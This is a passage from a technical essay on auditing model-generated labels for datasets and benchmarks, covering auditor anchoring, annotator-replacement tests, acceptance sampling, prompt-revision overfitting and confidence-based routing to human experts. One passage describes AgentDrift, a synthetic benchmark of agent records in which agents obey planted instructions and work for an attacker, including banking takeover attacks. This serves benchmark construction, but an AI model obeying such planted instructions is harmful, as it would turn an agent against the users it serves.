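If the relabelling of TACRED caught every wrong label but also replaced 5% of the correct ones, the same formula gives a true error rate of 19.9% instead of 23.9%.

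### Whether auditors should see the model's label

An auditor can review the labeller's verdict or label the item without seeing it. Reviewing the verdict is faster and can prevent slips, because a positive label prompts the auditor to look again for a false claim they might have missed. But it can also sway the auditor towards an answer they would not have chosen on their own, which is called anchoring.

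Showing auditors the existing label probably lowers their sensitivity and raises their specificity, and both changes reduce the observed error rate. Suppose 15% of the labels are wrong. Auditors who work blind catch 90% of the errors and wrongly reject 5% of the correct labels, so they report an error rate of 17.8%. Auditors who see the labels catch 60% and wrongly reject 1%, so they report 9.9%. The blind estimate is closer to the true 15%, but the benchmark would meet a 10% limit only if the auditors saw the labels.

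These rates are invented. The real effect will depend on the task and the auditors, so a team that wants to show labels should measure it. The team could randomly assign 200 items to blind review and 200 to review with the label shown, then compare the rejection rates. If reviewers rejected 12% of the items in blind review and 6% with the label shown, the difference would be barely statistically significant. It would show that seeing the label influences reviewers, but not which group is more accurate. To test accuracy, the team could plant known errors in both sets.

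Auditors can also reduce anchoring without hiding the label completely. Alt and colleagues gave their linguists a list that contained the original label, the models' predictions and other possible relations, without indicating where each option came from. A third linguist, who settled disagreements, was allowed to consider which label was the original.

In the 420-item audit of *MIRROR*, one of the benchmark's authors labelled the items with the automatic labels hidden, then reviewed the disagreements in a separate pass. The first pass agreed with the automatic labels on 89.8% of items. After the second, the paper reports a "genuine" error rate of 0.24%, or 1 item in 420.

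The 0.24% figure greatly underestimates the share of automatic labels that were wrong, because it leaves out the 40 cases in which software misread a model's response. The remedy for those cases is better software, but the recorded results were still wrong. With them included, the error rate is close to 10%.

The second pass covered only the disagreements, so it could clear labels the auditor had first rejected but couldn't find errors the auditor had first accepted. The error count could therefore only go down. The auditor also knew the source of each answer during that pass. The paper reports 86% agreement on the 50 items from the first experiment, which means 7 disagreements, but it gives a cause for only 6. If the seventh was a labelling error, that experiment had 2 errors in the 50 items.

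Five people later labelled 600 *MIRROR* items blind, which gives a rough idea of how reliable one auditor is. All five agreed on 85.5% of the items, and any two of them disagreed on between 3.7% and 10.3%. If each item has one right answer, at least one person is wrong whenever two disagree, so a pair's average error rate is at least half its disagreement rate, or about 2% to 5% depending on the pair. One person who errs that often can't establish by blind labelling that only 0.24% of the labels are wrong.

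### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

If people disagree with each other on 10% of items, it is unreasonable to expect a model to match any one of them on 99%. Two statistical tests therefore compare the model with individual annotators instead of with a fixed answer key.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that leaves out one annotator at a time. It needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 randomly chosen items. Suppose auditors A, B and C have each labelled the same 100 transcripts. The test first leaves out A and asks, for each transcript, whether the model or A agrees more with B and C. Two shares come out of this:

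- ρ_model is the share of transcripts on which the model does at least as well as A.
- ρ_human is the share on which A does at least as well as the model.

Ties count towards both. Because a model is much cheaper than a person, the test also gives it an allowance, ε. The null hypothesis is that the model is too far behind, and the alternative is that it isn't:

H₀: ρ_model ≤ ρ_human − ε

H₁: ρ_model > ρ_human − ε

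Suppose the model does better than A on 10 transcripts, A does better on 8, and they tie on 82. Ties count for both, so ρ_model is 92% and ρ_human is 90%. With an allowance (ε) of 10 percentage points, a paired t-test rejects the null hypothesis (p is about 0.003), so the model beats A. With no allowance, the same result could easily be due to chance. The choice of ε can therefore decide the outcome, and a team should fix it in advance.

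The test then repeats the comparison for B and C, with a correction for running several tests at once. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, which here means two out of three. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some prompt.

This test requires the same people to label all the items, which is often impractical with crowdworkers. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version in which different people can label different items, as long as each item has at least three human labels. This version repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three or more human labels for each. It measures how well those labels agree, replaces one label per item with the model's, and measures again. The agreement score is usually Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, like Cohen's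 kappa, but can handle more than two annotators.

If R_human is the agreement among people and R_mixed is the agreement after the replacement, the hypotheses are

H₀: R_mixed + ε ≤ R_human

H₁: R_mixed + ε > R_human

Here ε is the most the model may add to disagreement, by default 10% of the disagreement among people. If human agreement (R_human) is 0.70, disagreement is 0.30 and ε is 0.03, so the test is whether agreement with the model included (R_mixed) is above 0.67. The model passes if R_mixed + ε exceeds R_human in at least about 95% of the random draws.

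In simulations, about 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2, since below that there is little shared judgement for a model to preserve. They applied it to 18 models and 20 datasets, though not in every combination. With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%). With the best of five prompting techniques for each model, they passed in 95 (47%). The second figure may be slightly too high, because trying five prompts gives a model five chances to pass. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the dataset.

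A model that passes is about as good as one more annotator of the same kind, but its labels may still exceed the benchmark's error limit. If each annotator is wrong on 10% of items, a model that is also wrong on 10% can pass, even if the benchmark's limit is 5%.

Neither test can detect mistakes that the model shares with the auditors, because both use the auditors' collective answers in place of the truth. Suppose 10 of the 100 transcripts contain a subtle false claim that all three auditors overlook. A model that catches all 10 scores worse on those items than a model that overlooks them too. This matters most where models may already be more accurate than the available annotators. In those cases, the tests should at least include some items whose answers come from an independent source, such as a calculation or an official record.

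### Using a model to screen the annotators

Once a model agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, researchers may use it to look for careless annotators. Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auto-Features* while building a dataset of British car adverts. Annotators, mostly master's students, matched phrases such as "heated seats" to entries in the manufacturer's feature list for that car, usually choosing from about 16 options.

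The researchers first compared a Gemini model with the annotators on 1,301 records. Cohen's kappa was 0.68 between the model and a person, and 0.64 between two people. The 0.64 comes from just 118 pairs of judgements on a different selection of records, so the researchers claim only that the model is as reliable as an additional annotator. They also developed the prompt on those 1,301 records, which may have raised the model's score a little.

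The researchers then had the model label all 5,440 human-labelled records and scored each of the 44 annotator accounts against it. Under their preregistered rule, an account was suspect only if it agreed poorly with both the model and other people. The rule flagged no accounts because too few records had two human labels. The researchers then departed from the rule and removed two accounts that agreed poorly with the model alone, with kappas of 0.03 and 0.23. They replaced the 30 affected records with the model's labels.

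This procedure risks being circular. A team uses people's labels to establish that the model is reliable, then uses the model's labels to decide which people are reliable. Removing enough people who disagree with the model will raise agreement even if those people were right.

In this case the circularity probably did very little damage. The 30 records are about 0.6% of the total, and replacing them raised agreement between the model and people only from 0.687 to 0.693. The researchers had already measured the model's reliability on the 1,301 records, so that measurement didn't depend on the screening. They also read every affected record and found clear misunderstandings of the task, such as an annotator matching the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather steering wheel. That review is much better evidence of annotator error than the low kappas, since anyone can check it without trusting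 the model.

Having other people relabel the 30 records would have been cleaner, because a set described as human-labelled now contains some of the model's labels. Ventirozos and colleagues did keep adverts with such records out of the test set when they later trained a smaller model on Gemini's labels and tested it on human ones.

That experiment also shows how much the result depends on who does the checking. Gemini's labels had a precision of 77% against the human labels, which means the human labels disagreed with 23% of its matches. On a different set of records, two models from other companies, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, rejected only 1.5% and 2.3% of Gemini's matches. The samples and scoring differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large. One cause is that people often failed to mark features that an advert did mention. In a sample of 60 disagreements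 between the smaller model and the human labels, about a third were due to errors in the human labels. All three large models may also be too generous in the same way. People would need to reread the disputed matches to choose between these explanations.

A team can avoid the circularity by screening its annotators on items whose answers were established independently, as Stoica and colleagues did with their control sentences. A model can still suggest which annotators' work to review first, as long as a person then judges that work without seeing the model's answers.

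### Errors, ambiguity and bad definitions

Competent people can apply the same definition carefully and still disagree, but some of the apparent disagreement comes from how a team counts it. In *Auto-Features*, two annotators chose exactly the same set of features in only 53% of cases. In another 25%, their choices overlapped and one annotator had simply marked more. Some lists also contained the same feature under two names, so annotators could pick different entries and mean the same thing.

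When an auditor rejects a label, a team can ask two more people to judge the item independently and name the rule they applied. If both agree on the answer and the rule, either the labeller or the first auditor made a mistake. If they disagree because the rule allows both readings, the fault is in the rule. If the item doesn't contain enough information to decide, rewording the rule won't settle the label.

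TACRED has examples of the last two problems. Its guidelines had separate relations for an organisation that chooses to belong to another and one that the other owns. Stoica and colleagues found that people sometimes couldn't tell from the sentence which one applied and had to search the internet, so they merged the two relations. The definitions also didn't settle what "a native of Potomac" means. Alt and colleagues read it as both a place of birth and a place of residence, and let the sentence have two labels. Stoica and colleagues decided that "native" can only indicate birth. A label of "residence" is therefore an error under Stoica and colleagues' rule, but one of two correct labels under Alt and colleagues' rule.

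In their survey of annotation practice, Klie and colleagues suggest that, for ambiguous items, a checker should ask whether the label makes sense at all. This is a sensible way to judge labellers, since it doesn't penalise them for choosing one of two reasonable answers. But it is too lenient for a benchmark's answer key. If an item has two defensible answers and the key accepts only one, a system that gives the other loses a mark. Klie and colleagues also advise finding out why people disagree before removing items, and they prefer clearer guidelines to removal, which can make a dataset less varied.

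An audit report can separate labels that the definition doesn't settle from plain errors. Suppose the transcript auditors check 100 of the 2,000 positive labels and reject 8, and 3 of those 8 concern statements that were true last year, which the definition doesn't cover. Precision is then 92% if those 3 labels count as errors and 95% if they don't, and about 60 of the 2,000 positive labels depend on an unwritten rule. The 92 accepted labels may include similar cases in which the labeller and the auditors happened to make the same choice, so the team should reread those too before it estimates how many labels a new rule would change.

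## What happens when a batch is relabelled and audited again

A team whose labels fail an audit can correct only the errors the auditors found, have people relabel the whole batch, revise the prompt and have the model relabel the batch, or drop items. These responses differ mainly in how they treat the labels nobody has checked.

### Four responses to a failed audit

Correcting only the errors found takes the least work, but it also reduces the label error rate the least. For the chat transcripts, the rate would fall only from 4% to 3.8%.

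*TwinRouterBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for routers, which are programs that choose a language model for each step of an AI agent's task. Each label names the cheapest of four tiers of models that can handle the step. To label multi-step tasks, the researchers swapped in cheaper models one step at a time and kept each change if the agent still completed the task. A reviewer then judged 64 of the 632 steps in these tasks, about 10%, and found one that a cheaper tier could have handled. The researchers corrected that label before release.

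One error in 64 suggests about nine more among the 568 unchecked steps, although the 95% confidence interval runs from none to about 50. The reviewer checked only whether each label's tier was too high, so labels that were too low wouldn't have counted as errors. Yang and colleagues present the audit only as an internal check, and they report the 98.4% that were correct before the fix. That is the right figure to publish, because the 100% after the fix would apply only to the 64 steps the reviewer read.

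Having people relabel the whole batch deals with the unchecked labels but gives up most of the time saved by using a model. At two minutes each, the 9,500 unchecked transcripts would take about 317 hours. If only the positive labels had failed the audit, the 1,900 unchecked positives would take about 63 hours. The new labels would still contain some errors, as the new TACRED labels did.

Revising the prompt takes little work and affects every item, including those whose labels were already right. Suppose a new prompt corrects half of the 400 wrong transcript labels but spoils 2% of the 9,600 correct ones. The dataset then has 392 errors, almost as many as before, and 192 of them are new. The old audit gives little information about the new labels, so the team has to audit again.

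Dropping items can change the make-up of a benchmark. For *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) had a language model write 12,536 records of AI agents using software tools. In some, the agent reads a planted instruction and starts working for an attacker. A program discarded any record in which the agent used a tool that didn't exist in its setting. The model kept writing banking attacks in which the agent forwarded an email, but the banking agent had no email tool. The program rejected 2,160 of the 2,416 banking records in which the attacker was meant to take over completely, leaving 256 instead of the planned 720. Pinjari and Saint-Germain report the shortfall and its cause, which many teams that drop items don't do.

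### Why a guarantee from manufacturing fails

In manufacturing, a failed audit can improve a batch a great deal, because inspectors then check every item and replace the defective ones. The *average outgoing quality* is the share of defective items that remain, on average, after this process. O'Reilly's *Average Outgoing Quality*, a textbook extract, gives the formula

AOQ = p × P_a × (N − n) ÷ N

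where p is the share of defective items in the batch, P_a is the probability that the batch passes, N is its size and n is the sample size. Only the unchecked items in batches that pass can still be defective. In an example from Minitab's *What is an average outgoing quality (AOQ) curve?*, inspectors check 52 pens from a shipment of 5,000, and the average share of defective pens falls from 1.5% to 1.42%. The improvement is small because such a shipment would usually pass.

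As the incoming defect rate rises, the outgoing rate rises at first, then falls because more batches fail the audit and get a full inspection. The peak outgoing rate is called the average outgoing quality limit, which ASTM, a standards organisation, describes as the worst condition under this kind of inspection. For an audit that checks 100 of 2,000 labels and allows up to 10 errors, the peak is about 6.3%, reached when about 8% of the incoming labels are wrong. A manufacturer using this plan could promise an average of at most 6.3% defective items, however bad the incoming batches were.

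The promise depends on good replacements. ASTM gives no such limit for tests that destroy the item, because inspectors can't use them to screen a rejected batch. A language model that relabels a rejected batch creates a similar problem, since some of the new labels will be wrong too. If r is the error rate of the new labels, the formula becomes

outgoing error rate = (P_a × p + (1 − P_a) × r) × (N − n) ÷ N

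The table applies it to the same audit, assuming that the team corrects every error in the sample.

| Error rate before the audit | Batches that pass | Errors left if all new labels are correct | Errors left if 5% of new labels are wrong | Errors left if new labels are no better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 8% | 82% | 6.3% | 7.1% | 7.6% |
| 12% | 33% | 3.8% | 7.0% | 11.4% |
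| 15% | 10% | 1.4% | 5.7% | 14.3% |

In the last column, the audit's only benefit is correcting the 100 labels that people checked. There is no longer an upper limit, because a worse labeller produces a worse dataset.

Human inspectors also make mistakes. Case, Bennett and Schmidt calculated the average outgoing quality for inspectors who sometimes pass defective items and reject good ones, under nine policies for replacing items. A team that has people relabel its failed batches could do a similar calculation if it had measured its auditors' error rates. If it relabels with a revised prompt instead, it doesn't know r and needs another audit to estimate it.

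### Passing by luck after several rounds

Each new audit gives a bad batch another chance to pass. With 100 checks and at most 10 errors allowed, a batch with 15% wrong labels passes 10% of the time. If the team revises the prompt without improving the labels and draws a new sample each time, the probability of at least one pass in m rounds is

1 − (1 − 0.10)^m

The chance that a lucky sample passes the batch is 41% over five rounds and 65% over ten. This can happen without any dishonesty, because the team audits again after each fail and stops at the first pass.

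A batch that passes after a revision is most likely to still have too many errors when revisions rarely work. Suppose each revision has a one-in-five chance of cutting the error rate from 15% to 5%, and otherwise changes nothing. About 29% of the batches that pass after a revision would then still have 15% errors. The team should therefore publish the result of every round. If it drew several samples without changing the labels, it should combine them. For example, if four samples fail with 14, 16, 13 and 15 errors and a fifth passes with 10, the total is 68 errors in 500 checks, or 13.6%, which is clearly above the limit.

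Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) used a loop of this kind in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. Their benchmark has 12,000 questions in six domains, such as awards and rivers. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two given years. Most of the answers come from Wikidata, a public database, rather than from a language model. Two annotators per domain reviewed the entries and removed 19% of the remaining subjects, such as particular awards or rivers. The team then checked a random 50 entries per domain. If they found an error, they reviewed all entries with the same relation or type of subject again, then ran another round of checks. They stopped when a round found no errors, which took two rounds.

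If audits are repeated until one finds no errors, almost any dataset with a low error rate will eventually pass. If 0.5% of entries were wrong and the reviews fixed nothing, a sample of 300 would be clean 22% of the time, and at least one of five such samples would be clean 72% of the time. The effect is much smaller with two rounds. Allowing for both attempts raises the 95% upper bound on the error rate only from 1.0% to 1.2% for the full sample of 300, and from 5.8% to 7.1% for a single domain's 50 checks. The true rates are probably lower, because people reviewed the related entries between rounds and could add missing answers as well as correct wrong ones.

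The targeted review is a reasonable compromise, but it can miss isolated errors elsewhere. Ho and co-authors analyse a stricter version used in manufacturing, in which inspectors check the whole batch if the sample contains even one defective item.

Repeated attempts can also affect a single label. Yang and colleagues accepted a cheaper tier if any of three models in it completed the task. If each model had only a 30% chance of success, at least one would succeed 66% of the time. This fits their definition, under which a label means that some model in the tier can do the task. But when they ran one step from each of five kinds of task three times with the same model, four of the five steps failed once. A router that follows the labels exactly will therefore sometimes fail.

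### Using one sample to revise the prompt and to judge it

A different problem arises when a team tests a revised prompt on the same items it used to write the revision. Shrestha (2026), in *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, had GPT-4o mini decide whether listings from two online shops described the same product. With the first prompt, the model got 108 of 2,194 pairs wrong. A simple rule based on shared words got 67 of those pairs right. Many of these had the same product code but different descriptions, so Shrestha told the model to treat a shared code as strong evidence of a match and added two worked examples.

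Shrestha tested the new prompt on those 67 pairs and 50 controls. It fixed 28 of the errors and broke only one control. On all 2,194 pairs, however, F1 fell from 0.948 to 0.914, and the number of wrong labels rose from 108 to about 175. The model now relied too much on codes and missed more of the true matches.

Weighted correctly, the small test already predicted little or no improvement. It included 67 of the 108 wrong labels but only 50 of the 2,086 correct ones. If those 50 were typical of the correct labels, each represented about 42 pairs, so the one that the prompt got wrong suggested about 42 new errors. The prompt had fixed 28 errors, or perhaps 45 if it did equally well on the 41 that Shrestha left out of the test. The test was also far too small to rule out a loss, since one failure in 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 10%.

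Even a random sample becomes misleading if the team keeps using it to choose between prompts. Suppose the transcript team tries ten prompts on the same 500 transcripts, and every prompt has a true error rate of 4%. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the ten would make about 13 or 14 errors on average instead of 20, so its error rate would appear to be about 2.7%. Prompts for the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this effect. But if the team also reads the errors and writes rules to fix them, it adds another bias, because each rule is fitted to the transcripts it was written to correct.

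The obvious remedy is to draw a fresh random sample in each round. The team can then study the old errors freely, since the new sample will contain few or none of the same items. A bad batch can still pass by chance, so the team also needs a stricter limit. To keep the total consumer's risk at 10% over five rounds, it can allow a risk of 2% in each. With 100 checks and an unacceptable error rate of 15%, it would allow at most 7 errors instead of 10. A batch that stayed at 15% errors would then have a 6% chance of passing within five rounds, down from 41%. However, a batch with only 5% errors would fail an audit 13% of the time instead of 1%.

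A team that doesn't know how many rounds it will need can allow a risk of 5% in the first round and halve it in each later round. The total risk then stays below 10%, however many rounds there are. But a stricter limit is little help if the team reuses the same sample, because a prompt written to fix particular items may do well on them and badly on the rest.

An untouched final sample avoids both problems. The team sets aside some random items at the start, has auditors label them without seeing the model's labels, and keeps them away from anyone who works on the prompt. When the prompt is final, the team compares the model's new labels with the auditors' once. The auditors can label the items early because their labels stay valid whichever prompt the team chooses. If they had only marked the old model's labels as right or wrong, they might have to read the items again. If the new labels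 fail, the team can learn from the errors, but it then needs another final sample. A team that can check 1,000 items might use 600 for revisions and save 400 for the final sample. With 16 errors in 400, the interval for the error rate would be about 2% to 6%.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a more elaborate solution in 2015, the *reusable holdout*. The analyst tests each idea on the held-out items only through an algorithm. If the held-out result is close to the result on the development data, the algorithm returns the development result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out items. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. The held-out set is used up after a limited number of these noisy answers.

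With this method, a team could test many prompts and still detect when one fits the development sample too closely. But the guarantee requires a lot of data. With a few hundred labels, the noise the method adds would probably hide a difference of 2 or 3 percentage points between prompts, so an untouched final sample is better for most audits.

### How much prompt revision helps

People often revise prompts without reference labels, by reading the model's output and trying to fix whatever looks wrong. *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) tested how well this works. Twenty people, mostly graduate students, wrote prompts to make GPT-4o rate the sentiment of tweets about COVID on a five-point scale as they would themselves. Each participant revised the prompt at least four times, then labelled 50 tweets by hand, and the researchers scored every version of the prompt against those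 labels.

Average accuracy rose only from 54.2% to 55.3% after four revisions. Accuracy improved for 9 participants, fell for 10 and stayed the same for one, which is about what would happen if the revisions had no effect. With 50 test tweets, each tweet changes accuracy by 2 points, so many of the rises and falls may be due to chance. The study suggests that the revisions did little good, but it is weaker evidence that they harmed half the prompts.

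Reading more labelled tweets per round may help. Accuracy improved for 6 of the 10 people who received 50 per round, and for 3 of the 10 who received 10. The groups are too small to rule out chance. Accuracy improved for 2 of the 8 people who saw the model's explanations and 7 of the 12 who didn't, so the explanations didn't seem to help. Those who saw explanations also agreed more with each other when they labelled tweets by hand (average Cohen's kappa 0.33, compared with 0.19). He et al. suggest that the explanations drew people towards the model's view. If so, repeated rounds of relabelling and auditing can increase agreement by changing the auditors' judgements, even when the labels haven't improved.

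Reference labels give the loop a target, but a small set of them can make it unstable. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) had language models follow guidelines originally written for people to mark the names of diseases, chemicals and other entities in biomedical abstracts. In each round, the model labelled 10 documents, and the researchers' software compared the result with the reference labels and picked out the most common kind of error. The model then explained the error, turned the explanation into a general rule and added the rule to the guidelines. The loop stopped when F1 reached a set level or failed to rise. If F1 failed to rise, the last revision was discarded.

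Kim and colleagues then scored the guidelines on 100 other documents. The revisions raised F1 by 0.01 to 0.03 across three models and three datasets. The gains were statistically significant on all three datasets for Gemini but on none for DeepSeek. On the disease dataset, giving the models the original guidelines had raised F1 by 0.23 to 0.27, so the revisions added little by comparison.

One run shows why the gains were small. GPT-5 had missed seven mentions of general classes of disease in the 10 documents. After the first new rule, it missed only one, and five errors of another kind disappeared, but the rule also led it to mark some phrases it should have left alone. Kim and colleagues warn that a stopping rule based on 10 documents can be unstable. A good revision may fail by chance and end the loop, or a useless one may be kept. Because they measured the final result on separate documents,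 a bad decision in the loop could waste effort but couldn't inflate the published score.

Tai and Li used a larger development set and settled on their revisions before testing them on new documents. One of their two cases was a set of rules for sorting news reports about political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. The category "Other" had the lowest F1, partly because it was defined mainly by what didn't belong in it. Tai and Li rewrote that definition. They also changed the rule for assassinations so that a body with signs of violence counted only if the report indicated that someone had singled out the victim.

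| Gain in F1 after both changes | 573 development documents | 1,045 held-out documents |
|---|---|---|
| "Other" | 0.164 | 0.106 |
| "Riot" (definition unchanged) | 0.098 | 0.046 |
| Average of all 12 categories | 0.032 | 0.003 |

The changes improved "Other", the category they targeted, where the interval for the held-out gain runs from 0.031 to 0.185. But the average gain nearly vanished on the held-out documents. A team that looked only at the development documents would have wrongly expected better labels overall. Some shrinkage was likely, because Tai and Li chose "Other" for its poor score on the development documents, which may have been partly due to chance.

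A revision can also improve one model's labels and worsen another's. In the other case, which concerned politicians' claims of credit for summit outcomes, Tai and Li wrote a rule to fix errors by the model Gemma. The rule raised Gemma's held-out F1 for the targeted category by 0.044 but lowered Llama's average F1 across the categories by 0.035. A team that switches models should therefore audit its labels again, even if the prompt stays the same.

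Tai and Li also give a rough guide to the size of the held-out sample. If a revision fixes errors without causing new ones, about eight corrected items are enough to detect the improvement. Testing a fix for a flaw that affects a share p of a category therefore takes about 8 ÷ p held-out items from that category. In the transcript audit, 3 of the 100 positive labels concerned statements that were true last year. If a new rule settles such cases, the team would need roughly 270 held-out positives to confirm that it works, and more if the rule also creates errors.

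Revising the instructions can help far more when the originals are very poor. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's first instructions for generating agent records described the step labels only loosely, and they found that fewer than one in ten labels in attacked records were right. They rejected those instructions and wrote explicit rules for each label before accepting any records. They later audited 1,200 finished records, 200 from each of six types, and found that 99.6% had the right label on every step.

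That figure implies about five faulty records. Because the six types differ in size, the estimated error rate for the whole benchmark could be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.8%, depending on which types those records belonged to. The auditors could see the labels as they checked them, which may have made them too lenient, but neither leniency nor a lucky sample could plausibly explain a rise from under 10% to 99.6%.

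Before the manual audit, Pinjari and Saint-Germain had the model that wrote the records review them. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 harmless records designed to look like attacks, often because they contained suspicious content. The researchers read its reasons, decided it was wrong and didn't use its verdicts to filter the benchmark. If they had treated those verdicts as a failed audit and relabelled the records, they would have replaced labels that were almost all correct.

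## Sending only the uncertain items to people

The chat transcript team could keep the model's labels where its confidence is high and have people label the rest, instead of accepting or relabelling the whole batch. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes this as the dominant way to combine human and model labels. Choosing the confidence cut-off is hard because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong label.

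### An early version for images

Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015) sent only the uncertain images to people when they built *LSUN*, a collection of about 69 million training images in 30 categories. A web search for one category could return 100 million images, far too many for people to label.

In each round, the researchers drew 40,000 of the unlabelled images at random, and crowdworkers marked whether each one belonged to the category. The researchers trained a classifier on most of these images and used it to score every image. They held back 10,000 of the labelled images to choose two cut-offs. They set the upper cut-off so that 95% of the held-back images above it belonged to the category, and accepted every image above it. They set the lower cut-off so that only 1% of the held-back images that belonged to the category scored below it, and discarded every image below it. The images in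 between went into the next round. The rounds ended when few enough images remained for people to label them all.

On average, one human label settled about 40 images. Yu and colleagues report an average precision of more than 90%, based on an expert check of 2,000 images in 11 categories. Precision varied by category and was often around 90%, below the 95% that the upper cut-off was meant to ensure. Many of the errors were toys or computer-generated pictures. Crowdworkers often found the computer-generated ones confusing, and their mistakes distorted the sample used to set the cut-offs.

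Chance may have contributed too, because the researchers didn't allow for sampling error in the sample's 95%. They also don't report recall. If each round discarded 1% of the remaining true positives and accepted few of the others, ten rounds would lose nearly 10% of all true positives.

### Probably approximately correct labels

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) add a margin for chance in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*. The team chooses a limit ε on the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset, and a probability α with which it is willing to exceed that limit. The method then works as follows:

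1. The model labels all n items and gives each an uncertainty score, such as 100% minus its stated confidence.
2. Experts label a random sample of the items.
3. For every possible cut-off u, the team considers the errors that would remain if it kept the model's label for each item with an uncertainty of u or less, and experts labelled the others correctly:

   L(u) = (wrong model labels with uncertainty of u or less) ÷ n

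4. From the sample, the team calculates an upper confidence bound on L(u), which is too low with a probability of at most α.
5. Starting from the most certain item, the team raises the cut-off until the bound exceeds ε. Experts label that item and all the less certain ones.

Suppose the transcript team wants at most 1% wrong labels, with 95% confidence, and auditors label 1,000 random transcripts. If the sample contains four wrong labels below an uncertainty cut-off, the upper bound is 0.91%, but with five it is 1.05%. The team therefore goes through the sample from most to least certain and stops at the fifth error. If that error is in the 7,001st most certain transcript overall, the team keeps the model's labels for the first 7,000, apart from those the auditors corrected. People label the other 3,000, about 300 of which were already labelled in the audit.

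People would label about 3,700 transcripts in all. With random selection, they would have to relabel 7,500 to lower the error rate from the original 4% to 1%.

The team calculates thousands of bounds, each with up to a 5% chance of being too low. Testing so many cut-offs would normally require stricter bounds, but it doesn't here because L(u) never falls as the cut-off rises. A higher cut-off keeps more of the model's labels, which can add errors but can't remove any.

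Let u* be the lowest cut-off at which the true error rate exceeds ε. The labels meet the limit if the team stops at or before u*. The team can go past u* only if the bound at u* is below the true error rate there, which happens with probability at most α. The team doesn't know which cut-off is u*, but that is the only one where a bound that is too low can violate the guarantee.

The guarantee holds however poor the uncertainty scores are. Poor scores only mean that people have to label more items.

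### How much expert work it saved

Candès and colleagues tested the method on datasets that already had expert labels. They set the error limit at 5% and the confidence level at 95%, and ran each test 1,000 times. The last column gives the error rate that only 5% of the runs exceeded.

| Task | Error with model labels alone | Expert labels saved | Error with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 14% | 4.1% |
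| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18% | 3.8% |
| ImageNet photographs | 21.7% | 60% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet v2 photographs | 35.3% | 39% | 4.7% |

The labels came from old models, GPT-4o (2024) for the texts and the image classifier ResNet-152 (2015) for the photographs. A current model would probably make fewer errors and save more expert labels, but the savings also depend on how well its uncertainty scores separate right labels from wrong ones. GPT-4o was right about misinformation 81% of the time, but experts had to label 82% of the texts.

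Candès and colleagues compared the method with a fixed rule that keeps every label with a stated uncertainty below 10%. That rule broke the 5% limit twice, leaving 10.1% of the global warming labels and 7.1% of the misinformation labels wrong. A stricter cut-off of 5% met the limit on every task but saved less than 3% of the expert labels for misinformation. On political bias, the 10% rule met the limit and saved more labels than the method, but a team without expert labels couldn't have known that.

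GPT-4o was overconfident in these results. On the three text tasks, between 14% and 17% of the labels with a stated uncertainty below 10% were wrong.

Using two models saved many more expert labels than using one. On political bias, GPT-4o alone saved 14% of the expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%. A small program that learned which model to rely on for each article, and how much, saved 42%.

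When Candès and colleagues used a simpler confidence bound based on the normal approximation, the method saved slightly more labels, but the error rates in the last column rose to between 5.1% and 5.9%. An exact bound is therefore safer here too.

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method by sending the most certain items to a fast model, the middle group to a slower reasoning model and the rest to people. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, this cost 78.5% less than using experts for every item and kept the error rate below 5%.

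Two cut-offs weaken the simple proof. Moving an item from the slower model to the fast one can remove an error as well as add one, so Zeng and colleagues assume the slower model is more accurate. Many pairs of cut-offs can also lie just beyond the error limit, and a bad bound at any of them could let too many errors through. Zeng and colleagues say their method still needs no correction for this. A cautious team could check the chosen pair once on a fresh sample.

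### Limiting errors among the accepted labels

A 5% limit on the whole dataset's error rate allows a much higher rate among the model's labels. If the model supplies only a fifth of the labels, up to a quarter of those can be wrong. That may be acceptable for a benchmark's overall score, but it is a problem if someone uses only the model's labels.

Conformal labelling, which Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) present in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, limits the share of wrong labels among those accepted automatically. It also starts with a random sample that experts have labelled, but it compares each new item with the model's known mistakes. If the sample contains n₀ mistakes, an item's p-value is roughly

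p = (known mistakes with lower uncertainty + 1) ÷ (n₀ + 1)

A small p-value means the model is unusually certain about the item compared with the items it got wrong. The method accepts as many labels as it can, starting with the smallest p-values, while keeping the estimated share of errors among the accepted labels within the limit.

In the transcript example, the sample of 1,000 contains about 40 mistakes, so roughly 369 of the 9,000 unchecked labels are probably wrong. Four of the known mistakes have uncertainty below the cut-off the team chose earlier, which gives a p-value of 5 ÷ 41, or 12%. About 12% of the 369 wrong labels, or 45, should therefore fall below the cut-off, which is 0.7% of the 6,300 unchecked labels there. With an error limit of 1%, conformal labelling could accept more labels.

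It can do so because its guarantee is weaker in another respect. It limits the average share of errors over many repetitions, so a single run can exceed the limit. Huang and colleagues repeated one test 1,000 times with a 10% limit, using Qwen3-32B's answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. With 1,000 expert labels, 48% of runs exceeded the limit, though nine in ten stayed below 11.4% errors. With 100 labels, 46% exceeded it, and one in ten had at least 13.9% errors. With probably approximately correct labels, at most 5% of runs should exceed the limit at the settings used above.

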